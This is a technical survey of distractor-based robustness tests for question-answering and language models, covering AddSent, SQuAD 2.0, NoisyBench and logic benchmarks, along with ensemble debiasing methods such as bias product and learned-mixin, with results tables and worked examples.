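AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so its result does not show which one the model had relied on. Wang and Bansal separated the two effects, using a stronger version of BiDAF. They also created AddSentDiverse, which inserts each training distractor at a random place in the paragraph and takes its fake answer from the real answers to other SQuAD questions of the same type. For both retrained models, altered examples made up 20% of the training data.

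| Test | Original training (F1) | With AddSent examples (F1) | With AddSentDiverse examples (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| AddSent (distractor at the end) | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| AddSentMod (start, new fake answers) | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

The position of the distractor hardly affected the model with the original training. After training on AddSent examples, however, moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the F1 from 79.6 to 52.0, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another five points. Most of the failure on AddSentMod therefore came from the change in position.

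The model trained on AddSentDiverse examples did about equally well on all four altered tests. A separate comparison confirmed that the fake answers had some effect of their own. When the training distractors appeared in random positions but used a fixed set of fake answers, F1 fell from 77.4 to 73.7 on a test with new fake answers.

This is better evidence of progress than a high score on AddSent alone, but all four tests use distractors built from the question in much the same way. A model could do well on them by learning to recognise sentences produced by AddSent's word replacements. The results do not show how it would handle distractors made by another method.

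Wang and Bansal tried to reduce the remaining errors by giving the model an explicit signal when a word in the question had a synonym or an opposite in the paragraph. In the model trained on diverse distractors, the signal raised the F1 under AddSent from 77.0 to 78.9, and the score on the original questions recovered to 84.5. In the model trained without those distractors, the signal added only about two points to a score of 42.5. Their explanation is that ordinary SQuAD questions include too few cases in which a model needs to notice an opposite.

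The training methods developed for images do not solve the problem either. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes training BERT on small, gradient-based changes to its input. This improved its scores on AddSent and AddOneSent, but mostly because the model got better at SQuAD in general. Such training teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas AddSent tests whether it notices that a slightly different sentence means something else.

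Jia later described a dilemma in making distractors a standard challenge. Developers who know how the test distractors are made can add similar ones to the training data and score well without making the model more robust in general. But if they know nothing about the distractors, so many kinds are possible that it is unclear what to work on besides improving overall performance on SQuAD.

In 2018, Jia and his colleagues released SQuAD 2.0 to try to address part of the problem. It adds questions whose answers are not in the paragraph. Online workers wrote these questions to resemble answerable ones and made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. The questions were more varied than AddSent's sentences, but models trained on them soon did very well. Jia concluded in his thesis that the distractor experiments had influenced the dataset's design too much, and that the new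 questions were neither diverse enough nor similar enough to what real users ask.

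## Distractor tests on later models

### AddSent scores after 2017

The sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 all predate BERT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers should not cite the 2017 results as if they described current systems. He compared the model that did best on ordinary SQuAD questions with BERT and XLNet, a pre-trained model from 2019. The table gives F1 scores.

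| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

AddSent's distractors lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 points, BERT's by 23 and XLNet's by 20, so most of the improvement came with BERT. Part of that improvement probably reflects better reading comprehension in general, because the later models also made fewer errors on the original questions.

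Models with better ordinary scores did not always do better under AddSent, though. *QANet* (2018) describes a model released a few months before BERT that reached an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD's test set. Under AddSent it was about level with the single-model Mnemonic Reader, which had scored 46.6 under AddSent and 78.5 on the original questions. BERT-Base was two or three points better than QANet on ordinary questions but about 17 points better under AddSent. This comparison is rough because the ordinary scores come from different sets of questions, but it suggests that pre-training helped with distractors in particular, as it did with HANS.

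Researchers have also continued to train models to resist distractors. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that small changes to the model's input during training raised RoBERTa-Base's F1 by about 5% on AddSent and AddOneSent. Making the changes depend on whether a word belonged to the passage or the question added about 1% more.

Training on distractors produces much larger gains. Wang and Bansal had found that such training works better when the distractors vary in position and content. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, mixed AddSent examples into the training data of ELECTRA, a pre-trained model from 2020. They report exact-match scores, which are stricter than F1.

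| Model and training data | Original SQuAD (%) | AddSent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SQuAD only | 78.2 | 54.0 |
| ELECTRA-small, with 20% AddSent | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| ELECTRA-base, SQuAD only | 85.5 | 68.9 |
| ELECTRA-base, with 20% AddSent | 90.0 | 88.4 |

An additional loss that trained ELECTRA-base to rank the correct name above other names of the same type raised its AddSent score to 89.9%. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that a large enough model can resist distractors without doing worse on ordinary questions.

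These gains may be inflated. AddSent contains up to five versions of each question, all from SQuAD's development set, and the paper does not explain how it separated training examples from test examples. If versions of the same question were in both groups, the model could have learned the answers. ELECTRA-base also improved by 4.5 points on ordinary SQuAD, whereas training on distractors slightly lowered ordinary scores in the earlier experiments. Without AddSent training, ELECTRA-base still lost almost 17 points to the distractors, and this result is easier to interpret.

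### SQuAD 2.0 and unanswerable questions

A model can answer an AddSent question correctly by ranking the sentence containing the answer above the distractor, even if it would have taken its answer from the distractor had the passage contained nothing better.

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can reject the best available match when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original dataset. Suppose a question asks where Tesla moved, but the paragraph contains only the sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago. A model trained on the first SQuAD has to pick some words from the paragraph, and "Chicago" is the obvious choice. On SQuAD 2.0, the correct response is to give no answer.

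Earlier datasets also included unanswerable questions, but programs had generated them and models could easily identify them. The new questions were harder, at least at first. A strong system with an F1 of 86 on the first SQuAD scored only 66 on SQuAD 2.0.

### Fake chains of evidence

Large language models that are not fine-tuned on a dataset have less opportunity to learn its artefacts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether distractors could still mislead such models. They used HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with ten paragraphs and the answer requires information from two.

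They first tried AddDoc, an older attack that adds paragraphs sharing many words with the question. It had worked well against models fine-tuned on HotpotQA but had no effect on the three language models they tested. Llama-2-70B, for example, had an F1 of 53.9 without the added paragraphs and 54.6 with them.

Bhuiya and colleagues then built distractors that form a complete but wrong line of reasoning. One question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs ice hockey team played its home games.

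1. They split the question in two: which arena was it, and how many people can it seat?
2. A program changes a detail, here "home games" to "playoff games".
3. GPT-4 writes two fake paragraphs. One says that the team played its playoff games at the "Maple Leaf Arena", and the other says that this arena holds 4,500 people.
4. The fake paragraphs replace two of the irrelevant ones, so the total stays at ten.

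A careful reader would reject the fake chain because the question is about home games. The models often followed it.

| Model | Original F1 | F1 with fake paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4, two fake paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four fake paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |

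They tested GPT-4, the strongest model available to them, on just 250 examples because of the cost. The other rows combine questions with two or four fake paragraphs.

The language models and the fine-tuned Longformer seem to have had different weaknesses. Longformer's F1 fell by 23.7 points when all the fake paragraphs imitated only the second half of the question, which asks for the answer itself, and by 19.9 points when they imitated both halves. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, with drops of 16.1 and 24.4 points respectively. Longformer was apparently more sensitive to text that resembled the answer sentence, while GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to text that matched the whole question.

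The evidence that these distractors do not fool people is weaker than it was for AddSent. Five people answered 49 of the altered questions, seeing only the relevant lines and choosing from four or five options. On average they got 70.6% right, and combining their votes gave 84.6%. Nobody answered the same questions without the fake text, so the distractors' effect on people is unknown, although Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that there is none.

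### NoisyBench

In January 2026, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, introduced NoisyBench, a much broader distractor test. It draws on eleven existing datasets that cover questions about retrieved documents, mathematics and other reasoning, the use of software tools, and undesirable tendencies such as social stereotyping. The 2,766 questions each come in four versions:

- without a distractor;
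- with random documents;
- with random conversations between users and chatbots;
- with a "hard negative", which looks relevant to the question but doesn't help to answer it.

The document datasets already had hard negatives, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them for the other tasks. A language model then checked that each distractor neither changed the correct answer nor revealed it. This check is weaker than the human checks on AddSent, so some distractors may have made the correct answer doubtful.

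Lee and colleagues tested seven models that reason step by step before answering. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest average score without distractors, 77.8. Random documents lowered its score to 70.8, a relative drop of 9.0%. Random conversations lowered it by 19.6%, and hard negatives by 38.3%.

These averages are harmonic means, so low scores affect them more than they would affect an ordinary average. The harmonic mean of eleven scores is 11 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For example, the ordinary average of 80 and 20 is 50, but their harmonic mean is 2 / (1/80 + 1/20) = 32. A large fall on a few datasets can therefore lower the average more than a moderate fall on all of them.

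Ordinary averages of the same scores fall less for Gemini-2.5-Pro, by 7.5% with random documents and 29% with hard negatives. The difference is greatest for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Lee and colleagues report that hard negatives lowered its average by 80.6%, but its ordinary average fell by about 45%. Much of this difference comes from one tool-use dataset, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

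Gemini-2.5-Pro's average was ordinary, but its results varied widely by task. Hard negatives lowered its score from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultiHop-RAG, a dataset of questions that require several retrieved documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on a set of customer-service tasks for a shop. Its score on problems from a mathematics competition fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

Lee and colleagues also argue that random text is enough to undo a model's safety training. Their main example is Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. But in their results table, 60.5 is the score with hard negatives, and the score with random documents is 90.0. Unrelated text did more damage on the shop tasks, where random conversations lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 74.8 to 40.0.

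Lee and colleagues sorted the distractors into five groups by how similar they were to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that the extra steps dealt with text that looked relevant.

#### Rewarding the use of helpful passages

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three smaller models. The table shows their average scores with hard negatives, again as harmonic means.

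| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Different prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer and the passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A reward for the final answer has the same limitation as the ordinary training loss, because it is equally high whether the model used the right evidence or guessed. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward, called Rationale-Aware Reward. The training examples included a helpful hint among the distractors, and the model received the second reward if it copied or paraphrased the hint in a marked part of its reasoning,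 as judged by another language model.

The combination gave the best result for all three models, but the second reward added only about two points for each. For the two smaller models, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward. Lee and colleagues generated the hard negatives for training with the same procedure that produced many of those in the test. They checked that no examples overlapped, but the models could still have learned to recognise the style of the distractors, as BiDAF apparently did when Jia and Liang retrained it.

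*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model from November, describes a similar problem. The developers asked the model factual questions both with and without retrieved documents, which covered related subjects but did not contain the answer. The documents lowered its score by 30–40%, although the model could have ignored them and answered from memory. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

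### Irrelevant rules in logic problems

Many models are much less affected by irrelevant information in formal logic problems. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 2,880 problems, each with a set of rules and a conclusion. A rule might specify what follows if a food item is perishable and served hot. The model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown, and the three labels are equally common.

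Zheng and colleagues added up to 20 distractor rules to the problems. Each shares a term, such as "perishable", with the real rules but cannot change which conclusions follow.

| Model | No distractors (%) | 10 distractors (%) | 20 distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
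| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 87.7 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort lost less than two points. Reasoning made a large difference for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but it didn't guarantee robustness. Qwen3-32B also reasons before answering, and it lost 26 points.

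The additional rules also lengthened the problems by about 600 tokens on average. To test whether length alone lowered the scores, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of meaningless filler to the original problems. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7%, almost the same as without the filler, so the content of the rules caused nearly all of its drop in score.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) used even more distractors but made them easier to ignore. The relevant rules form a four-step chain (if A then B, if B then C, and so on). The terms are random strings, and the distractor rules use strings that never appear in the chain. Nine of the sixteen open-weight models tested stayed at least 95% accurate with up to 128 distractor rules. The others fell below that level at 32, 64 or 128 rules, and the lowest score was 65%.

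The correct answer to every problem in this part of the benchmark was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% without reading the rules. Seven of the sixteen models had been trained to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning, and four of these were among the nine that stayed accurate. In a later part of the benchmark, where the expected answer was "Indeterminate", these four scored almost zero and usually answered "True". Their accuracy in the earlier part is therefore weak evidence that they can ignore distractors. The problems from Zheng and colleagues are a better test because no single answer is correct more than a third of the time.

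### Irrelevant, similar and false text

The logic results do not contradict NoisyBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than Gemini-2.5-Pro, the tasks are very different, and the added text relates differently to the question.

Word matching fails on AddSent, but it is enough to find the relevant text when the added text has nothing in common with the question. In Islam and colleagues' problems, the model only has to follow the strings that connect the given fact to the conclusion.

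When distracting text resembles the question, matching words is not enough. The model must detect that a sentence is about a different Super Bowl, for example, or that a paragraph is about playoff games. The distractors in AddSent, the fake chains and NoisyBench's hard negatives all require this kind of distinction, and Zheng and colleagues' rules require it to some extent. High accuracy with 128 unrelated rules therefore does not predict how well a model will do on these tests.

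Added text can also give a false answer to the question. If the paragraph on Super Bowl quarterbacks ended with the claim that Jeff Dean was the 38-year-old quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, it would support two answers, and Jia and Liang's workers would have rejected the added sentence for that reason. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, measures how often irrelevant context changes a correct answer to a wrong one and tests misleading context separately. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

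When the text contains a false statement, the right answer depends on whether the model should trust the text, rely on its own knowledge or point out the conflict. Islam and colleagues tested models on such text by adding a rule that contradicted a step in the chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. None of the sixteen models came close to 95%. Gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 72.5%, among the best. But the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when the rules conflicted, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the label is a convention of their benchmark.

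A single false premise can cause the same difficulty. In one of Zheng and colleagues' problems, the premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the model must decide whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a power of two minus one). DeepSeek-V3.2 combined this premise with the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "True". The expected answer was "Unknown", because the stated rules do not include that fact. DeepSeek's answer is reasonable, however, if the model may also use the definition of a Mersenne number.

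## Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's ensemble training

Jia and Liang retrained a model on examples with distractors, but it failed when new distractors differed from those in its training data. In 2019, Clark and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need such examples. It starts from a known shortcut, such as "the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question".

Two other groups developed the same basic method at about the same time: He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. Of the three groups, Clark and colleagues tested it on the widest range of tasks, including reading comprehension and questions about images.

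### Two stages of training

The first stage trains a bias-only model, which can use only the superficial pattern. For the word-matching shortcut in SQuAD, its input might be only the number of words each sentence shares with the question. The bias-only model can be any program that produces probabilities.

The second stage trains the main model on the same examples. For each example, both models make a prediction, a formula combines the two, and training uses the combined prediction to calculate the loss. Training changes only the main model's parameters. At test time, only the main model is used.

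If the pattern gives the right answer, the bias-only model already makes the combined prediction good. The main model would then lower the loss only slightly by learning the same pattern, and can lower it more by learning something else.

### The bias product

The simplest formula multiplies the two models' probabilities. If the main model gives label *j* the probability *pⱼ* and the bias-only model gives it *bⱼ*, the combined probability is

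*p̂ⱼ* = *pⱼbⱼ* / (the sum of *pₖbₖ* over all labels *k*)

Clark and colleagues call this the bias product and write it as *p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*). The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

Suppose there are three labels. The bias-only model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the untrained main model gives each one third. The combined probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table compares the bias product with ordinary training, where the loss is computed from the main model's probabilities alone. The last two columns show the size of the gradient on the correct label's logit, which is the main model's score for that label before the softmax. A larger gradient means the example pushes the model more strongly to raise that score.

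| Correct label | Loss, ordinary | Loss, bias product | Gradient, ordinary | Gradient, bias product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Second | 1.10 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The main model therefore learns less from examples where the pattern is right and more from those where it is wrong.

Suppose ten examples contain the same cue and the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate, so eight examples have the first label and each of the other two labels appears once. In ordinary training, the eight push the first label's logit up with a total strength of 8 × 0.67 ≈ 5.3, and the other two push it down with 2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.7, so the main model learns the cue. With the bias product, the totals are 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 upwards and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 downwards. These cancel, so the examples give the main model no net push towards using the cue.

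If the main model had already learned the cue and also gave the first label a probability of 0.8, the combined probability would be about 0.97. The upward push would then be 0.24 and the downward push 1.94, so training would make the main model rely on the cue less.

Karimi Mahabadi et al. and He et al. both describe the two extremes. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the example has no effect on the main model. If it gives every label the same probability, the example has the same effect as in ordinary training.

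### The assumption of conditional independence

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with a short derivation. Let *B* be the features the bias-only model uses, *R* the rest of the input and *c* the label. The derivation assumes *B* and *R* are conditionally independent given *c*, which means that once the label is known, *B* provides no further information about *R*. The sign ∝ means "equal, apart from a factor that is the same for every label".

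1. By Bayes' rule, *P*(*c* | *B*, *R*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *R*) × *P*(*B* | *c*, *R*).
2. By the assumption, *P*(*B* | *c*, *R*) = *P*(*B* | *c*).
3. By Bayes' rule again, *P*(*B* | *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *B*) / *P*(*c*).

Together, these give

*P*(*c* | *B*, *R*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *R*) × *P*(*c* | *B*) / *P*(*c*)

The left side is the best prediction from the whole input, which the combined model learns to make. The bias-only model supplies *P*(*c* | *B*), so the main model has to supply *P*(*c* | *R*), the prediction from everything except the pattern. Researchers usually can't train a model to make this prediction directly, because they can't remove a pattern like word overlap from a pair of sentences without changing the rest.

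Clark and colleagues leave out *P*(*c*), the overall frequency of each label. The labels in MNLI are about equally common, so the omission makes no difference there. Their bias-only models for reading comprehension cannot easily learn these frequencies, and for image questions they wanted to remove the effect of common answers anyway.

The derivation also requires the bias-only model's probabilities to be accurate. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, point out that the ideal main model gives each label a probability proportional to *P*(*c* | *B*, *R*) / *b*. Suppose that there are three labels, a cue indicates the right one 80% of the time, and the rest of the input is uninformative. If the bias-only model gives the indicated label 0.8, the ideal main model correctly gives each label one third. But if the bias-only model is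 overconfident and gives the indicated label 0.95, the ideal main model gives it only about 0.10, so the cue counts as evidence against that label.

Xiong and colleagues proved that, in tasks with two labels, the main model agrees less often with the correct rule as the error in the bias-only model's probabilities grows beyond a threshold. They also tested a bias-only model that predicts MNLI labels from word overlap, using the same features as Clark and colleagues, and found that its probabilities did not match the actual label frequencies.

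### Learned-mixin

Conditional independence often fails because the rest of the input shows whether the pattern is reliable. Clark and colleagues created an artificial case by adding a token to the start and end of each hypothesis in MNLI. In 80% of the training examples, the start token matched the correct label with 90% probability and the end token was "0". In the other 20%, the start token was random and the end token was "1". The end token thus indicated whether the start token was reliable, but the bias-only model saw only the start token.

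Over the whole training set, the start token matches the label about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3). An accurate bias-only model therefore gives the matching label a probability of 0.79 in both groups. This is too low for the first group, where the token matches 90% of the time, and much too high for the second, where it matches a third of the time.

The main model's input includes the end token, so it lowers the loss by correcting both errors. If it used only the added tokens, it would assign the label indicated by the start token a probability of about 55% in the first group and 6% in the second. A model that ignored the start token would assign that label 33% in both. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5% in the second group. This is above 6%, presumably because the main model also used the sentences, but below 33%, which shows that the model had learned to treat the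 start token as evidence against the label it indicates.

Their solution, called learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much weight to give the bias-only prediction for each input:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*)

The weight *g*(*x*) is softplus(*w* · *h*), where *h* is the main model's last hidden layer and *w* is a learned vector. Softplus, defined as ln(1 + *eᵃ*) for an input *a*, is always positive, so the weight can't reverse the bias-only model's ranking of the possible answers.

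The next table shows how different weights change bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

| Weight *g* | Bias-only probabilities after weighting | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.16 |

A weight of 1 gives the bias product, and a weight near 0 removes nearly all of the bias-only model's influence. In the artificial dataset, learned-mixin set the weight *g* to almost exactly 0 when the start token was random and to about 1.91 when it was informative. The main model then assigned an average probability of 34.5% to the label indicated by a random token, very close to the 33% of an unbiased model.

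### The entropy penalty

The additional freedom can let the main model learn the cue. Suppose again that a cue makes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 the best combined prediction. The ensemble can produce it if the main model ignores the cue and *g* is 1, or if the main model learns the cue and *g* is 0. The loss is the same either way, but the second case is equivalent to ordinary training. Xiong and colleagues note that the guarantee for the ideal main model does not hold for learned-mixin, because *g* is trainable.

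Clark and colleagues found that *g* did sometimes fall close to 0. They therefore tested a third version, learned-mixin +H, which adds a penalty to the loss:

*R* = *w* × *H*(softmax(*g*(*x*) log *b*))

Here *H*(*z*) = −Σ *zⱼ* ln *zⱼ* is the entropy, and *w* is now a single number that sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 1.10*w* if *g* is 0 and 0.64*w* if *g* is 1, so training favours the solution in which the main model ignores the cue.

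But the penalty keeps falling as *g* rises above 1. When *g* is 2, the penalty is only 0.16*w*, and the combined prediction stays the same if the main model gives the first label a probability of 6%. A strong penalty can therefore train the main model to predict against the pattern, much as an overconfident bias-only model can.

Unlike the other methods, learned-mixin +H has a penalty strength, *w*, that must be chosen in advance. Clark and colleagues chose it using test-set scores, which they call an important caveat. None of the datasets had separate development data that differed from the training data in a similar way, and earlier work on image questions had also used test scores this way. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 on one artificial dataset to 2.0 on AddSent, so a developer without the test data would have had little idea which to use. The learned-mixin +H results therefore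 reflect a well-chosen penalty and probably overstate how well the method would do on an unknown test.

### Reweighting

For comparison, Clark and colleagues trained the main model alone, weighting each example by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. In the ten-case example, the eight cases that follow the cue get a weight of 0.2 each, or 1.6 in total, and the two exceptions get 0.9 each, or 1.8 in total. The first label's share falls from 80% to 47%, still above the one third that would make the cue uninformative. Xiong and colleagues describe an alternative that weights each example by one divided by the bias-only probability, which would give the three labels equal total weight.

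### Artificial cues in MNLI

Clark and colleagues evaluated the methods on five kinds of data. They used main models that were known to work well and did not tune them further.

| Evaluation | Pattern in the training data | Input to the bias-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial MNLI | An added token gives information about the label | The added token |
| VQA-CP | Certain answers are common for each type of question | The type of question |
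| HANS | Pairs that share many words are usually entailments | Five measures of shared or similar words |
| AddSent | The answer is often near words from the question | A word-matching score for each sentence |
| TriviaQA-CP | No question asks about a place, or none about a person | The kind of name each word belongs to |

The first evaluation used three versions of MNLI with added tokens. In "Indicator", the token at the start of the hypothesis matches the label 80% of the time. In "Excluder", it matches only 3% of the time, so it rules out one of the three labels. "Dependent" has tokens at both ends. In the table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy (%) with random tokens, and the second is the accuracy with tokens as informative as in training. The main model was a recurrent network, which reads words in order.

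| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Bias product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Training with random tokens | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

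A model that ignores the token should have the same accuracy in both tests, so the gap in accuracy measures how much a model still relies on the token. On Dependent, the gap was about 25 points with ordinary training, 13 with the bias product and 2 with learned-mixin.

Reweighting had little effect on Excluder. The bias-only model gives nearly every correct label a probability of about one half, so nearly all the weights are also about one half. Clark and colleagues see this as a general weakness of reweighting, which needs at least a few examples in which the pattern is absent or misleading.

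These datasets are the best case for the ensemble methods, because the bias-only model receives exactly the feature that carries the unwanted information. Even so, no method quite matched the model trained with random tokens.

### VQA-CP

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. Many answers are easy to guess without looking at the picture, because the answer to "How many ...?" is often "2" and the answer to "What color is ...?" is often "white". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors") in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* to test whether models rely on such guesses.

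They took the training and validation questions from the existing VQA dataset and grouped them by their first few words and their answer. Questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" formed one group, and those with the answer "black" formed another. They put each whole group into either the new training set or the new test set. Version 2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The procedure also kept unfamiliar vocabulary to a minimum, and 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions.

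A program that always gives the most common training answer for each question type scored 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. The VQA-CP v2 score would have been zero if the human annotators had always agreed on the answers.

For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model whose only input is the question's type, one of 65. Their main model was BottomUpTopDown, a widely used system.

| Method | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) | Gain over ordinary training (points) |
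|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.18 | – |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 0.9 |
| Bias product | 39.93 | 0.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.69 | 9.5 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.05 | 12.9 |

The best earlier method in their comparison had reached 42.33%. Learned-mixin beat this without a penalty to tune, so about nine of the 13 points gained do not depend on tuning a penalty on the test set.

The weight *g* seems to have worked as intended. Its correlation with the bias-only model's expected accuracy was 0.77 on the test data. The weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer "no" was correct, and zero for "Is this a photo or painting?", which begins the same way but can't sensibly be answered "no". The bias product doesn't allow for this distinction, which may explain why it hardly helped.

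*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) lists the scores by answer type and adds scores for models trained and tested on ordinary VQA v2, which the 2019 paper does not report. Its overall VQA-CP figures differ slightly from those above.

| Method | VQA-CP, yes/no (%) | VQA-CP, number (%) | VQA-CP, other (%) | Ordinary VQA v2, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
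| Learned-mixin | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 | 63.3 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 56.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on yes-or-no and number questions. On the remaining questions, which have many more possible answers and are much harder to guess, no method gained more than a point. The penalty also lowered accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 by seven points, mostly because of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. This drop would be expected if the penalty had made the model avoid common answers. Avoiding them can help on VQA-CP, because answers that are common in training are usually rare in the test, as Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*.

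A later experiment addressed part of the tuning problem. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) repeated the VQA-CP test with LXMERT, a stronger pre-trained model. They chose the penalty using 40,000 test questions that they excluded from the final score. Learned-mixin +H raised accuracy from 57.65% to 70.32%, about the same gain as before, so the earlier gain did not come from choosing the penalty on the questions used for the final score. However, the tuning questions still came from the changed distribution, and a developer would not normally have such questions. On new questions with the same distribution as the training data, the method lowered accuracy from 76.95% to 70.78%.

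### HANS

Clark and colleagues trained on MNLI with a linear classifier as the bias-only model, to reduce the reliance on word overlap that HANS tests for. Three of the classifier's five features were whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, what percentage do, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The other two used word vectors to measure how similar the words of the two sentences are in meaning.

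The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over eight runs. The columns for entailed and non-entailed pairs are averages over the three heuristics in HANS.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS, all (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 60.6 |
| Bias product | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
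| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
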